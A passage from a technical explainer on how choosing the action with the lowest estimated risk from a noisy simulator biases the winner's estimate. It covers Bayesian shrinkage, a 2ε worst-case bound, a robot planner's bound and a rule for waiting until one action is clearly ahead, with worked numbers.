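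When the limit is fixed, Prinster and colleagues change the order of the search, starting from a policy already known to be safe and considering policies progressively further from it. They stop before the first policy whose estimated risk, with a safety margin, exceeds the limit. This means a distant policy that would pass by luck can't be chosen if a nearer one has failed. Their proof that the average harm stays within the limit requires the procedure to be stable, meaning that replacing one data point changes the result only a little.

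### When some estimates are noisier than others

The risk of doing nothing is known to be 15%, so it has no noise to correct. The correction raises the command's estimated risk from 13.5% to 16.7%, so doing nothing now has the lower estimated risk. The correction can also reverse the order of two simulated commands.

Suppose commands A and B both come from the pool, where true risks have a mean of 20% and a spread of 3 percentage points. The simulator is accurate for A, which is familiar, and much less accurate for B, which is unfamiliar.

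| | Command A | Command B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 16% | 12% |
| Noise σ | 1 point | 6 points |
| Weight w | 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 | 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2 |
| Corrected risk | 20 − 0.9 × 4 = 16.4% | 20 − 0.2 × 8 = 18.4% |

B's estimated risk is 4 percentage points lower than A's, but its true risk is on average 2 points higher. B would be the better choice only if its estimate were below 2%. There is still a chance that B is the safer command, but only about 24%.

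Smith and Winkler, quoted by Ben-Haim, note that the correction "may affect the recommendations" as well as the estimates. It can have a large effect on the choice when the agent compares many commands. With ten familiar and ten unfamiliar commands, the lowest raw estimate usually belongs to an unfamiliar one. But the unfamiliar command with the lowest estimate has an average true risk of 17.9%, compared with 15.6% for the familiar command with the lowest estimate.

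Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for such a correction would come from. He proposes choosing the option that could tolerate the largest error, relative to the noise σ in its estimate, and still meet a required standard. For a risk limit L and an estimated risk R̂, an option's tolerance is (L − R̂)/σ. If the limit is 20%, A can tolerate an error of 4 times its noise and B only 1.3 times, so the method picks A. If the limit is 15%, A's estimated risk already exceeds it, so the method picks B.

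B has the higher corrected risk, but under the prior used above it is also more likely to be below the 15% limit, with a chance of about 10% compared with about 7% for A. B is therefore the better choice if all that matters is getting under the limit, and A is better if the aim is to minimise expected harm. An agent that could also do nothing at a risk of 15% should choose neither.

### A guarantee that needs no prior

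Suppose the simulator's estimate for every candidate is within ε of the true risk. Let c be the chosen candidate and s the safest one. Then

R_c ≤ R̂_c + ε ≤ R̂_s + ε ≤ R_s + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle step holds because c has the lowest estimate. The chosen action is therefore at most 2ε riskier than the safest candidate, and its estimated risk is too low by at most ε.

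The number of candidates K doesn't appear in the guarantee because the argument uses only the errors for c and s. Adding candidates may change which actions these are, but each error is still at most ε. If ε stays fixed as K grows, the guarantee can only improve, because the safest candidate in a larger set is at least as safe as before.

Two candidates are enough to reach the limit. If ε is 2 points and the true risks are 5% and 9%, the simulator could estimate both at 7%, and the agent might then pick the action that is 4 points riskier.

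No ε is certain to cover every candidate, because normally distributed errors have no maximum. To keep the same probability of covering them all, ε has to grow with the number of candidates. The table gives the ε that covers all candidates at once in 95% of decisions when σ is 3 points. The last column shows how much riskier, on average, the chosen action is than the safest candidate in the pool where true risks have a spread of 3 points.

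| Candidates | ε needed | Guarantee (2ε) | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 points | 16.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 10.4 points | 20.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 12.1 points | 24.3 points | 2.8 points |

The guarantee is very loose for this pool because it allows for the largest errors falling on the two candidates where they would do the most harm. But it holds for any pattern of errors within ε, including patterns that would make the Bayesian correction fail.

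Testing the simulator doesn't easily establish ε either. Suppose one action in 1,000 has a hazard that the simulator omits. A test on 300 random actions would include no such action 74% of the time, and the largest error in the test would then be too small to serve as ε. A search over 1,000 candidates would include at least one such action 63% of the time.

### The bound for a robot planner

*World Action Planner*, published in July 2026, applies this argument to its robot planner. A video model predicts what each candidate movement would lead to, and a vision-language model ranks the results. Compared with the best candidate, the chosen one loses at most

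2Lε + ranking error.

Here ε is the largest error in any predicted rollout considered at that step, and L converts errors in a rollout into errors in value. The second term is needed because the ranking model can pick the wrong candidate even from the predicted rollouts.

A complete bound must also allow for good actions that aren't among the candidates. With a dense grid of N candidates, this term shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions searched. Halving it takes four times as many candidates when the planner searches over position in a plane, and eight times as many when it also searches over rotation. The terms for prediction and ranking errors don't contain N, so once they dominate, adding candidates no longer improves the bound. According to the paper, the robot's choices can keep getting better even after the bound stops improving.

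Adding a candidate can raise ε, the largest error among the rollouts considered, but can never lower it. So a wide search isn't necessarily as safe as a narrow one, even though N doesn't appear in the formula. The planner limits this problem by comparing only a few neighbouring positions, spaced about half an object's width apart.

The researchers never measured ε. They expect the assumption connecting rollout errors to value to fail first, since a video model can be accurate almost everywhere and still show one contact between objects that wouldn't happen, which is enough to reverse a comparison. Instead of measuring ε, they tested how often the ranking model picked the same candidate from predicted rollouts as from exact ones. The picks matched in 82%, 90% and 78% of 50 groups of candidates in three kinds of task, compared with 52%, 64% and 44% for an older video model. The new model clearly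 preserves the ranking better, but the test doesn't put a limit on how bad the mistakes are. It counts a disagreement between two nearly equal actions the same as one between a good action and a useless one, and it counts the picks as matching even if the ranking model makes the same wrong choice both times.

### Waiting until one action is clearly ahead

An agent can use the same inequality to check whether its leading candidate is certain to be the best. If another candidate's estimate is more than 2ε above the leader's, its true risk must be higher too, because errors of at most ε each can't close the gap. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, November 2026) turns this into a rule for planning with video models. It calls actions within 2ε of the leader "contended", and the planner acts only when no other action is contended.

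Otherwise, if a contended action is rare in the training data, the planner requests new recordings of it. If all the contended actions are well represented, the planner doubles the number of rollouts, adds more well-represented candidates, and checks again.

Kim and colleagues' ε is a root-mean-square error estimated from recorded examples, so it is closer to σ than to a worst case. A lead of more than 2ε is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the leader is safer. In the pool with noise and true spread both at 3 points, a runner-up exactly 6 points behind the leader is truly safer 16% of the time. An agent following the rule would also be slow to act there, since the leader among ten candidates is more than 6 points ahead in only about 6% of decisions. If the agent has to act immediately and the noise is equal across candidates, it should still take the leader, because a contended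 lead doesn't make another candidate a better choice.

Their ε also leaves out errors that all actions share. That is right for ranking actions, but a simulator that underestimates every action's risk by 5 points could pass the test and still lead the agent to act when it should do nothing.

The experiments support checking the data before widening the search. In a simulated task of pushing blocks to a target, Kim and colleagues measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best available action and 1 is the average for a random one. When 5% of the recordings showed something other than the default action, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 cut regret from 0.39 to 0.18 for a model retrained for planning. When only 0.5% of the recordings did, the same change raised regret from 0.75 to 0.77 for the standard model. These figures measure how well the planner reached its target, not harm, and the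 study doesn't test the 2ε rule separately from the extra rollouts it triggers.

### Correcting the winner's estimate

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian adjustment can correct the comparison with doing nothing, and so can new rollouts of the winning action. The adjustment also handles unequal noise if the agent knows how noisy each estimate is. New rollouts help less when more of the error comes from the simulator's own mistakes, because they repeat those mistakes. In the ten-candidate example, if all the error comes from sampling, the new estimate averages 16.7%, the same as the true risk. If half of the error variance comes from the simulator, the new estimate averages 15.1%, barely above the 15% risk of doing nothing. If all of it comes from the simulator, the new estimate is still 13.5%, and the agent still acts when it shouldn't.
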